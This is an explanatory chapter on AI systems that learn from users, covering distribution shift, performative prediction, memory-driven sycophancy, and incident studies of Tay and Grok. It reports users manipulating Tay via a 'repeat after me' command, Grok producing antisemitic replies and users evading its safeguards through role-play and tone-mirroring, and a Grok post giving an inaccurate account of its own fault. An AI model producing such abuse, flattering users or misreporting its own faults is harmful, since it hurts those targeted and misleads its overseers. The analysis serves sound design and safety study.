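# Designing AI systems that learn from their users: when deployment differs from what designers expected

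## What a decision model is and how its real inputs come to differ from the expected ones

A decision model is a system that maps an input to a choice, a prediction, an answer or an action. A spam filter maps an email to "keep" or "discard", a bank's credit model maps a loan application to a risk of default, and a chatbot maps a message to a reply. Designers build these systems on assumptions about what the inputs will be, but users also send inputs that nobody planned for. If the system learns from its users, those inputs also change how it behaves. Much of the design work is therefore finding out how far the real inputs differ from the expected ones and deciding how the system may respond.

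### Models, training data and the deployment environment

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system for software that repeatedly chooses between options. It divides each interaction into three steps, a structure that fits most online services. The application receives a context x, takes an action a, and then observes a reward r, a number that scores the result. On a news site, the context is the reader's location and browsing history, the action is the article placed at the top of the page, and the reward is whether the reader clicks. In a data centre, the context is the hardware and failure history of a machine that has stopped responding, the action is the number of minutes to wait before rebooting it, and the reward is the negative of the total downtime. The decision model is the rule that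 takes a context and returns an action.

In machine learning, an algorithm fits that rule to training data, a collection of past inputs that usually comes with right answers or scores. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of this training for chatbots. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it towards good replies, for instance by using example answers or a second model that grades the first one's replies.

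The deployment environment is everything a system encounters in use, including people, inputs, other software and incentives. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) compare a cleaning robot in a flat with one in a park, where weather, seasons and uneven ground add ways to fail. They also point to a weakness in held-out accuracy, the usual test of a model. Designers set aside part of their data before training and measure how often the trained model gets it right. The score carries over to real use only if the deployment environment has the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same inputs in the same proportions with the same right answers, and often it does not. A chatbot with a good held-out score may still handle misspellings or an unfamiliar dialect badly.

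A system can also learn from what it encounters in use. A social-learning interaction is an exchange with people from which a system picks up behaviour, whether or not its designers intended it to. The standard cautionary example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users steered into posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) uses "social learning" broadly, for any learning that the actions and products of others influence, so a model trained on human writing is already a social learner. But the survey also notes that most of the successes came from fixed datasets, which, unlike users, do not change in response to what the model does.

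### When the mix of inputs changes

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every pair of input and answer, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input arrives. P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

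A change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic facts and, over the years, starts to get a different sort of customer.

Two types of input are enough to show the damage. Suppose a model is right on 95% of type A inputs and on 60% of type B. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each type is. The designers expected 95% type A and 5% type B, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 93.25%. In use the mix turns out to be 60% and 40%, and the same sum gives 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81%. The model is unchanged. Per 10,000 inputs:

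| Mix | Type A inputs | Type A errors | Type B inputs | Type B errors | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected (95/5) | 9,500 | 475 | 500 | 200 | 675 | 93.25% |
| Actual (60/40) | 6,000 | 300 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,900 | 81% |

Errors nearly triple, and type B's share of them rises from 30% to 84%. The expected mix also made the success rate on type B hard to measure, because a test set of 1,000 inputs in that mix contains only about 50 of type B. With 50 answers, an estimated success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

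*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this pattern sub-population shift, in which each group stays the same and only the groups' proportions change. The example assumes that the input shows its type. If a child and a doctor ask the same question but need different answers, a change in the proportion of children to doctors also changes P(y|x).

The mix of requests does shift this much in real products. Chatterji and colleagues found that 53% of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, were unrelated to work in June 2024, and 73% were a year later. Work messages more than tripled in that time, but the others grew eightfold. Most of the change came from existing users asking for different things, so a designer who tracked only new sign-ups would have missed most of it. The work share kept falling through December 2025, according to OpenAI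 data in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

None of those figures shows that the replies got worse. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested whether replies get worse in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They took real English requests sent to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024 and sorted them by date, type of user and place. They then trained three small open models on one slice of the requests and tested them on another. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of the same base model trained on data that matched the test slice. When the slices came from different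 periods, the mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. It lost 87% and won 2% when they came from different user groups, and lost 88% and won 1% when they came from different places.

The "73% average loss" is the average share of comparisons lost, and two equally good models that never tied would each lose half. The effect of time is modest, perhaps because both models had trained on the same early months. The effect of user group is very large, and better data from one group cannot explain it, since every group was used for both training and testing. Repetition might explain some of it, because heavy users sent the same templates repeatedly and the matching model's training data may have contained near-copies of the test requests. Since the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, the result applies mostly to small specialised products with their own distinct users.

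### When the right answer to the same input changes

A model can be wrong even when its inputs have exactly the distribution the designers expected, P(x), because the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, P(y|x), has changed. This is commonly called concept drift. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. Agarwal and colleagues encountered concept drift on MSN, Microsoft's news portal, where breaking news changed many readers' interests at once, so the same reader with the same history now wanted a different article. They kept training the model on new clicks and reset the learning rate every day, since most algorithms of this type otherwise grow less sensitive to new data the longer they run.

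*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because it changes P(y|x), which is what this kind of model estimates. After a change of mix, the old examples are still true, so designers can keep using them while they collect more of type B. Concept drift makes some of the old examples false. It is also harder to notice, because designers can detect a new mix from the inputs alone but need to know the right answers to detect concept drift.

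### When people change their behaviour because the model is there

Elections and breaking news happen whether or not anyone runs a model, but a model's predictions can also change the conditions it predicts. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a side road is the fastest way home from a concert, a large part of the audience may take it and cause a jam. The prediction fitted the traffic data but became false because drivers followed it.

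Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes it with a distribution map, D. If θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and right answers that arises once people respond to a model with those parameters. Training picks the θ with the lowest average error on the initial data, but the deployed model receives data from D(θ), for which that θ is probably no longer the best choice. Retraining on the new data produces a new θ, which changes the distribution again. Whether this cycle settles depends on how strongly people respond.

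Unlike the drivers, some people do try to fool the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a bank's model. The bank can also cause the defaults it predicts, if it charges risky customers more interest and they cannot repay their loans as a result. Some institutions want their predictions to change outcomes. Certain American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them. When the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, so a plain accuracy score would count that success as an error.

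*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) measured how readily ordinary people adjust their behavior to an algorithm. The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 participants. Some read that the algorithm learns mainly from likes and dislikes, some read that it learns from listening time, and the rest got no such detail. Only the description of the algorithm differed between the groups. The likes group pressed the like and dislike buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for the listening-time group. Separately, participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than participants who did not.

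The listening-time group also used the buttons less than the group without details, although neither group's instructions mentioned buttons. This suggests that participants weren't simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The evidence is weaker for listening itself, because the description made no clear difference to how long people stayed with a song. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they also try to influence the algorithms on the platforms they use; some ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it. Likes therefore partly reflect people's taste and partly their attempts to influence the algorithm, and a designer who trains on likes is training on both.

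### Four routes by which users change the system

In all these cases the model stayed the same. Many systems also change with use, and users can influence them through the current conversation, stored memory, retraining, and the changes that developers make in response.

Learning within the current conversation lasts the shortest time. Whatever a user writes becomes part of the input for the next reply, so the replies change but the parameters do not, and the effect ends with the conversation. Stored memory carries the effect into later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes how software extracts short snippets from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and inserts them into the model's input.

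Even without retraining, the effect can be large. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of interactions from a small sample of 38 people and tested for sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when given synthetic context, which suggests that extra text can have this effect even when it contains nothing about the user.

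Retraining lets one user's behavior influence what the system does for all the others. The operator logs what people did, adds it to the training data and deploys a model with new parameters. Agarwal and colleagues ran this as a continuous loop, and they stress that such logs only cover the options the system chose. A news site's logs show whether readers clicked on the sports article it showed them, but not whether they would have clicked on the politics article it left out. The system therefore reinforces its own bias unless it sometimes tries alternatives.

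Finally, users affect the system through its developers, who read complaints and usage figures and change it by hand. Chatterji and colleagues mention occasional updates to ChatGPT's parameters and to its system prompt, the written instructions that accompany every query. At MSN, editors overrode the model's choices by locking breaking stories in place. None of this requires a learning algorithm, so users can still influence a system after its team turns off automatic learning.

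### How much of the response designers can anticipate

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use "solipsistic" for the approach they object to, which treats the world as a fixed source of data that does not react to the system. They distinguish change that comes from outside, such as the seasons, from change that the system provokes. They argue that the second kind, which comes from people, organisations and other algorithms, has a structure, and that these responses are "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, writers accept an autocomplete tool's suggestions, their prose becomes more uniform, and the tool then trains on that prose. Motor insurers set prices by monitoring how customers drive, which changes the driving and therefore the risks being priced. Each time search engines revise their rankings,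 the tools that websites use to climb them adapt.

Trivedi and colleagues explain that a model exploits regularities in past data, many of which hold only as long as other people keep behaving as they did before. Exploiting these regularities gives those people a reason to change, and the more heavily the system exploits them, the sooner they disappear. They derive this formally, but assume that people's adaptations are strong and harm the system's performance. Adaptations sometimes help, as when a driver brakes more gently because the insurer is watching, which is what the insurer hoped for.

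Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable model could not learn to predict how people will react to it, because no data exist on how people will treat a system that has never been in wide use, people react to predictions about themselves, and the possible combinations of reactions are far too many to model. This is a fair case against forecasting the details. The case that reactions are "predictable in kind" rests on examples in which people adapted, without a count of the systems to which nobody did, so it gives little idea of how large a response to expect. Designers can still use it. Before releasing a model that screens job applications, a company can write down that applicants will rework their CVs to suit it and that recruiters will shift their criteria around it, even if nobody can yet estimate the size of either change.

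## Writing down who will use the system and what they will send it

A company can check its guesses about job applicants and recruiters only if someone has written those guesses down. Most design teams have a typical user and a typical request in mind, but they often don't record them, and people on the same project may be picturing different ones.

### Assumptions that never reach the people who need them

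For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya interviewed 20 practitioners about false assumptions that had caused trouble in real projects. In such projects, data scientists usually build the model, software engineers fit it into a larger product and operations staff run it, and each group knows things that the others need. The researchers identified 140 mismatches from the interviews and traced them to 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on.

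Of the missing information, 36% concerned the trained model itself, such as test cases or known limitations. Another 15%, or 34 instances, concerned the model's purpose, including the business goal, what would count as success, and how anyone would use the output. A further 8% concerned the inputs that arrive in use. The most common gap in that group was statistics on live inputs, without which data scientists could not tell whether their training data resembled those inputs. Some engineers also complained that the test data they received left out faulty inputs and inputs unlike the training data.

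These figures are not a failure rate, because Lewis and colleagues counted a case only if sharing information would have prevented it. They also recruited interviewees from their own professional contacts, and most of the interviewees were data scientists. Still, the interviews show that experienced teams lose this kind of information. None of the study's seven categories covers users' motives, so a team could fill in all seven without asking who might want to misuse the product.

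### How to write an assumption that someone can check

A designer can start by asking who will use the system, what they will send it, why, and in what setting. Each answer needs a reason to believe it, a way to check it, and a plan in case it is false.

"Users will be friendly" is too vague to check. Suppose instead that a public library plans a chatbot and writes down that 90% of messages will be in English, because that was the share in last year's emails. The library can sort the first 100 messages by language. If 78 are in English and 22 are not, a chi-square test compares those counts with the expected 90 and 10:

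χ² = (78 − 90)²/90 + (22 − 10)²/10 = 1.6 + 14.4 = 16

If the assumption were true, chance would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 16 or more less than once in 10,000 samples. The library now knows that it needs better replies in other languages. Lewis and colleagues want to automate such checks by storing the expected distribution in a file that software can read and testing live inputs against it.

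Users' motives are harder to check by counting. Suppose a user study of 3,000 conversations contains no attempt at abuse. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A rate just under 1 in 1,000 is therefore still plausible, and at that rate a bot that replies 96,000 times could face nearly a hundred attempts. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers behave like the public, but people who have agreed to help a company have little reason to attack its product. Designers learn more about motives by paying people to attempt abuse.

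### What Microsoft expected of Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The bot had the personality of an American aged 18 to 24, and it told jokes, played games and commented on users' selfies. Two days later, Microsoft published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), in which Peter Lee of Microsoft Research explained how the company had come to release the bot.

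Microsoft had launched a chatbot called XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by Lee's account some 40 million people were using it. (*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives 20 million registered users.) XiaoIce's success made Microsoft wonder whether a similar bot would do as well in a very different culture, and Tay was its first attempt to find out. Microsoft "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. It then released Tay on Twitter, where the company expected to learn more from a much larger audience.

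According to Neff and Nagy, XiaoIce and Tay produced replies by storing past conversations as "scenarios", searching them for situations like the current one, and ranking the possible answers. The XiaoIce team said that the bot's known scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations, and the head of the team wrote that it had entered a loop of self-learning and would only get better. Microsoft likewise told the public that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

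Within hours, users got Tay to post racist and sexist abuse and deny the Holocaust. Microsoft began deleting tweets and took the bot offline. By then Tay had been on Twitter for about 16 hours, according to an article extract on Microsoft's news site, and had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users who exploited a vulnerability. It said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

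A week later Tay came back online, by accident during testing according to Microsoft, and this time it failed without an attacker. Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, describes it as stuck in a loop, rapidly messaging itself and several other accounts and repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest".

### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports, based on a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Anyone who told the bot to "repeat after me" could dictate a tweet. Repeating text this way doesn't require learning from it, so the command would have kept working even if Microsoft had switched the learning off.

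Tay also posted offensive tweets without any such request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay mentioned Hitler in its answer. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review doubted that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry, it replied with a crude remark about a singer. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cult" and said that it loved feminism.

Tay may have picked up lines like these from users after its launch. But the blog Smerity argues that many of the worst tweets came from data Microsoft had used before the launch, and that the bot was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". Users could also have drawn out an offensive answer by phrasing a question a certain way, without changing the bot. Tay's contradictory remarks about feminism are explained at least as well by a program retrieving the stored line that best matches each question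 as by users having taught it an opinion.

Microsoft's records could settle this by showing whether a line Tay used was in the original data or in an earlier message sent after the launch. Microsoft published neither the data nor the messages. It declined to explain how it had written the algorithm, according to NPR's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), and the BBC reporter Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that the apology did not say exactly what the vulnerability was. On launch day, Fortune (2016) could report only that Microsoft had combined public data, AI and material from writers who included improvisational comedians.

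Microsoft also has not said whether "repeat after me" was a deliberate feature. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* attributes it to a rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, citing an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student. That is an outsider's inference from how the bot behaved, and Microsoft has not confirmed it. The popular story that Twitter taught Tay to be racist in a day is therefore only partly established. Users certainly made Tay post racist text, but it is unclear how much the bot learned from them, as Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* noted at the time.

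### The assumptions behind the launch

Microsoft never published a list of its assumptions. Its apology, its publicity and the design of the bot imply at least these:

| Assumption | What happened | A check before release |
|---|---|---|
| **Users:** young Americans will treat Tay much as Chinese users treat XiaoIce | A hostile group arrived within hours | Open the bot to a few hundred ordinary Twitter users first |
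| **Motives:** people will chat for entertainment | Some found it entertaining to make the bot post abuse | Pay outsiders to get the worst possible tweet out of it |
| **Inputs:** messages will be conversation | Users sent a command that let them dictate tweets | List every command the bot obeys and try each with abusive text |
| **Inputs:** the filters cover what users will try | Slurs and Holocaust denial got through | Run the filters on real abusive posts, including reworded ones |
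| **Inputs:** messages come from other accounts | On its return, Tay replied to itself in a loop | Feed the bot its own output |
| **Setting:** what worked on Chinese networks will work on Twitter | Users faced fewer restraints, and screenshots outlived the deleted tweets | Compare the two settings point by point, including who removes posts |
| **Learning:** more conversation will make the bot better | Unknown, because Microsoft released no records | Compare replies to the same questions before and after a batch of hostile chats |
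| **Oversight:** staff will notice trouble in time | The public saw many offensive tweets before Microsoft removed them | Decide in advance what triggers a shutdown, and rehearse it |

Some of these checks are very quick. A developer who knew about the repeat command could have tested it with a slur in under a minute, and one who didn't would have found it by listing the commands. The filters show why an entry has to be specific. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, concluded that the company had apparently not filtered particular words such as racist labels, whereas Microsoft said it had done a lot of filtering. Both can be right, because flyingpenguin found that Tay did have rules to thwart trolls on some subjects, such as Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, but a topic filter does little against a user who dictates the whole sentence.

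The assumption about the setting was the hardest to test in advance, and XiaoIce's record was misleading evidence for it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who pointed out that censors in China remove unacceptable posts and that users hold back for fear of losing their accounts. Nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, he wrote, because the messages would disappear. If he was right, XiaoIce seemed well behaved partly because its network was policed, and Microsoft could not bring that policing to Twitter. Like a held-out accuracy score, XiaoIce's record did not carry over to a different setting. Microsoft had said it wanted to learn about the cultural difference, which was a reason to begin with a small audience.

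### How the product's description affects its users

Users read about a product before they try it. Tay's Twitter profile, for example, advertised a bot with "zero chill". Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested how much such descriptions matter in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. In their two main experiments, 260 people planned a trip by text chat with what they thought was a bot. Five trained customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read. In the first experiment, the description compared the bot to a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, and a control group read no comparison.

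Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to cooperate with the bot and help it. The average was 4.39 when the description suggested low competence and 3.69 when it suggested high competence, although the same people had written the bot's replies. Ratings were higher for warm descriptions (4.23) than for cold ones (3.85). People also wrote more to a bot with a warm description, 101 words compared with 82, but the kinds of words they used did not differ measurably.

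The effect of competence was reversed among another 80 people, who read a description of the bot but did not chat with it. They were more willing to cooperate with a bot that sounded competent (2.80 against 1.58) and about twice as interested in trying it. A modest description may therefore please the people who use the product but put off many who might have tried it. Warmth helped both before and after use, so it looks like the safer choice.

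Khadpe and colleagues then asked 50 people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots. They rated Tay's as competent and very cold, while Microsoft presented XiaoIce as a "sympathetic ear". The researchers say this is consistent with the two bots' fates but can't prove that the descriptions caused them. The study also paid its participants to book a trip and did not measure attempts to corrupt the bot, so we can learn little about trolls from its results. Mitsuku, another of the five, had a warm description, yet up to 30% of the messages it received were antisocial. The researchers attribute this to the claim that it was the world's best chatbot, but with only five cases it is easy to find an explanation for each.

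A designer can test this by showing different descriptions to randomly chosen groups of new users and counting the hostile messages from each group. The wording will never be the only influence, because people already have their own ideas about AI. AIhub describes a newer study in which a representative sample of Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ___" more than 12,000 times in 2023 and 2024. The most common answers were "tool", "brain" and "thief".

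### Whether Microsoft could have foreseen the attack

Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse and missed one. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reply that the fault lay in expecting to know the attacks in advance. They define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions, and argue that it always has this sort of vulnerability. Ordinary software stays fixed after release, so somebody can usually trace a failure to the code, but learning software may do things that nobody on the team can predict or explain. They write that ignorance of a program's future behaviour "is no excuse". Developers may not be able to foresee a particular failure, but they can foresee that there will be unforeseen ones, and should reduce that risk before release.

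People had mistreated computer agents and misused bots before Tay. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study in which people were rude to computer agents and tried to dominate them. Ingram recalls that in 2015 Coca-Cola launched a bot to retweet messages from fans, and the media company Gawker got it to post extracts from *Mein Kampf*. Tay's repeat command, on Twitter a year later, was very similar. Ingram quotes the AI expert Azeem Azhar, who thought that simple precautions would have been enough: a list of banned terms, a narrower range of replies, or a few days of moderation by hand.

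The Coca-Cola bot also weakens part of the argument, because people can abuse a bot that only retweets and learns nothing. If Tay's repeat command was a fixed rule, ordinary testing should have caught it, and the case against learning software then depends on the tweets whose origin nobody outside Microsoft knows. The word "always" also needs qualifying, because XiaoIce used much the same technology with tens of millions of people and had no comparable scandal. A weakness that every such system shares may therefore do little harm in one setting and a great deal in another.

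Even so, Miller and colleagues set the more useful standard, because designers will always miss some attacks, and those who expect this will limit the damage. They want the first learning to take place in a controlled environment with volunteers, and independent boards to review such projects, much as universities review research on people. They also ask developers to be open about what they do not know and to test for longer before exposing the public to a system. They point to Candid as a safer design. It was a social network whose learning software scored users' posts for negativity and held back the worst. The software could still block a harmless post, but it did not write anything the public would read.

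### Whether reviewers could have kept the offensive tweets from the public

Miller and colleagues call human monitoring the minimum for Tay's first 24 hours and say that it would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive behaviour. That would be true only if reviewers had approved each tweet before it appeared, since staff who watch a live account can only delete what people have already read.

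Tay's 96,000 tweets in 16 hours come to 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute. If r is the number of tweets per minute and s the seconds a reviewer spends on each, the number of reviewers needed at any moment is

N = r × s / 60

At six seconds a tweet, N is 100 × 6 / 60 = 10. Ten people for 16 hours is 160 hours of work. Khadpe and colleagues paid the workers who played their bot $10 to $20 an hour. At those rates the job would have cost between $1,600 and $3,200, which Microsoft could easily have afforded.

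Six seconds is a short time to review a tweet, however, because the reviewer also has to read the tweet it answers. A reply of "yes" can be harmless or vile depending on the question. At 30 seconds a tweet, Microsoft would have needed 50 reviewers, and 150 in an hour when traffic was three times the average, unless it let replies queue or limited how many people could talk to the bot. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if 1,000 of the tweets were offensive and they wrongly passed 2% of them, the public would still have seen 20. A few dozen reviewers could have stopped nearly all the offensive tweets, but probably not every one.

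The method does not scale well. Neff and Nagy report more than 10 billion conversations for XiaoIce, which is roughly 9,500 a minute over two years. Even if each conversation had contained only one reply, reviewing the replies at six seconds each would have kept about 950 people busy day and night.

Approving tweets before they were posted would also not have changed how Tay learned. Miller and colleagues say that the attackers "would not have known whether they had been successful", which leaves open the possibility that the attack would have worked. If Tay was storing what users sent it, the abuse would have kept accumulating while reviewers blocked the resulting tweets. To prevent that, Microsoft would have had to control what the bot learned from as well as what it posted.

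## Deciding whether and how the system should learn from its users

Microsoft advertised Tay as a bot that would get smarter with every conversation, so learning was part of the product. Other designers can choose to fix the model's weights at release, let it adapt within a conversation, store a memory of each user, retrain it every few weeks or months, or retrain it several times a day. Many products combine several of these.

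| Option | What it gains | How fast an error spreads | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Tests from before release still describe the same model | Present from the first day, but users add no new errors to the weights | Everyone on that version | Release a corrected model |
| Learning within a conversation | Users can correct a reply at once | By the next reply | The people in the conversation and anyone who reads it | Start a new conversation |
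| Stored memory | Users need not repeat themselves | By the next conversation | Usually one user | Find the entry and delete it |
| Periodic retraining | The model takes in new facts and loses common faults | Not at all until release day, then all at once | Everyone, including people who gave no feedback | Restore the old weights and remove the bad data |
| Near-continuous retraining | The model follows changes in use within hours | Within hours | Everyone on the new version | Restore an earlier version, after working out which one was sound |

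### What fixed weights cost, and what retraining risks

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual practice of training a model once and then deploying it unchanged, because the model meets an enormous range of tasks but "gains nothing from these interactions". Even if a thousand users correct the same mistake, the next user will still encounter it. The paper also explains that learning from use is difficult because the company's servers usually have no access to the files and software a user is working with, and because people respond in words, whereas standard training methods need a score.

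*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train a model directly on what users write in reply. Suppose someone asks for a summary, gets a full page, and writes "shorter, please". The model can already write a shorter summary once it has read the complaint. The method compares the model's original behaviour with what it would have done had it seen the follow-up message, and trains it to behave more like the second. Training on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, improved scores on tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. However, because the conversations were recorded earlier, users could not react to the retrained model. The method also applies a correction from one conversation to everyone, including users who may want the full page.

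Frequent retraining creates more opportunities to release a faulty model. A company that releases a model every three months makes four releases a year, while one that releases every five hours could make 1,752. Suppose each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.999⁴, or about 0.4%, with four releases and 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵², or about 83%, with 1,752. This overstates the difference, because a five-hour update changes much less than a three-month one and is probably less risky. But for the yearly risk to be the same, each five-hour update would have to be about 440 times less likely to contain such a fault.

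### How users changed Grok's behaviour without retraining it

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when people type "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. In an hour, it repeated more than 100 times a trope that neo-Nazis use to dehumanise Jews, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office.

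xAI published an explanation a few days later, and the website *groks instructies* reproduces most of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input added a set of outdated instructions. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and that no other service using its models had the problem. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. Even if they noticed only at noon, Grok stayed online for another three hours.

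To find the cause, xAI removed or varied parts of the instructions and compared the results. It blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

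An instruction to match a thread's tone produces friendly replies in a friendly thread and more abuse in an abusive one. That abuse then becomes part of the thread, which the bot reads as input the next time someone tags it. Grok picked up the behaviour from its users in this way, without any change to its weights. An abusive thread had no direct effect on other threads, but the faulty instructions applied to all of them, so the problem appeared across X at once. Because the threads were public, the audience was also far larger than for a private chat.

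Some evidence suggests that xAI's account is incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not include that line among the outdated ones it blamed. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the trouble peaked within hours of the 7 July update. But the new line and the outdated ones encourage similar behaviour and may have worked together, and xAI did not publish the results of its experiments.

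Copying the thread also cannot explain everything, because Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Users quoted by CBS News thought Grok was taking information from far-right troll accounts, which would be another way for users' posts to enter its input. One Grok post attributed the behavior to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's explanation. That post is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of its fault without any record of the cause.

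Removing the outdated instructions fixed the immediate problem, but Grok also imitated users outside those 16 hours. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads between March and October 2025. They found that Grok generally withstood direct abuse, but users got around its safeguards by asking it to play a character or getting it to mirror their tone. The outdated instructions were live for less than a day of those seven months, so they probably explain only a small part of this behavior.

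A team that keeps its model's weights fixed therefore still has to test how the model behaves in hostile conversations, and has to treat a change to the instructions as a new release. xAI said it already tested Grok's instructions against the range of personas found on X, but it did not explain how the outdated instructions got through. After the incident, it replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that the fix worked. The repair was quick because deleting a few lines of text is much easier than retraining a model.

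### How Cursor taught its Tab model when to suggest nothing

The coding tool Cursor retrains models on live use within hours. SpaceX, which also owns Grok, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The work described here began under the old name.

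Cursor first used the approach on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. If the prediction looks good enough, the editor displays it and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turned this into a reward signal, which training uses to make high-scoring outputs more likely. (RL is reinforcement learning, the name for training of this kind.)

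Suppose Cursor wants Tab to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.40, a suggestion has an average reward of 0.15, so it is worth making. At p = 0.10, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on any further suggestions that could follow it. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, reportedly used a separate filter to hide suggestions scoring below 15%, but Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing the bad ones.

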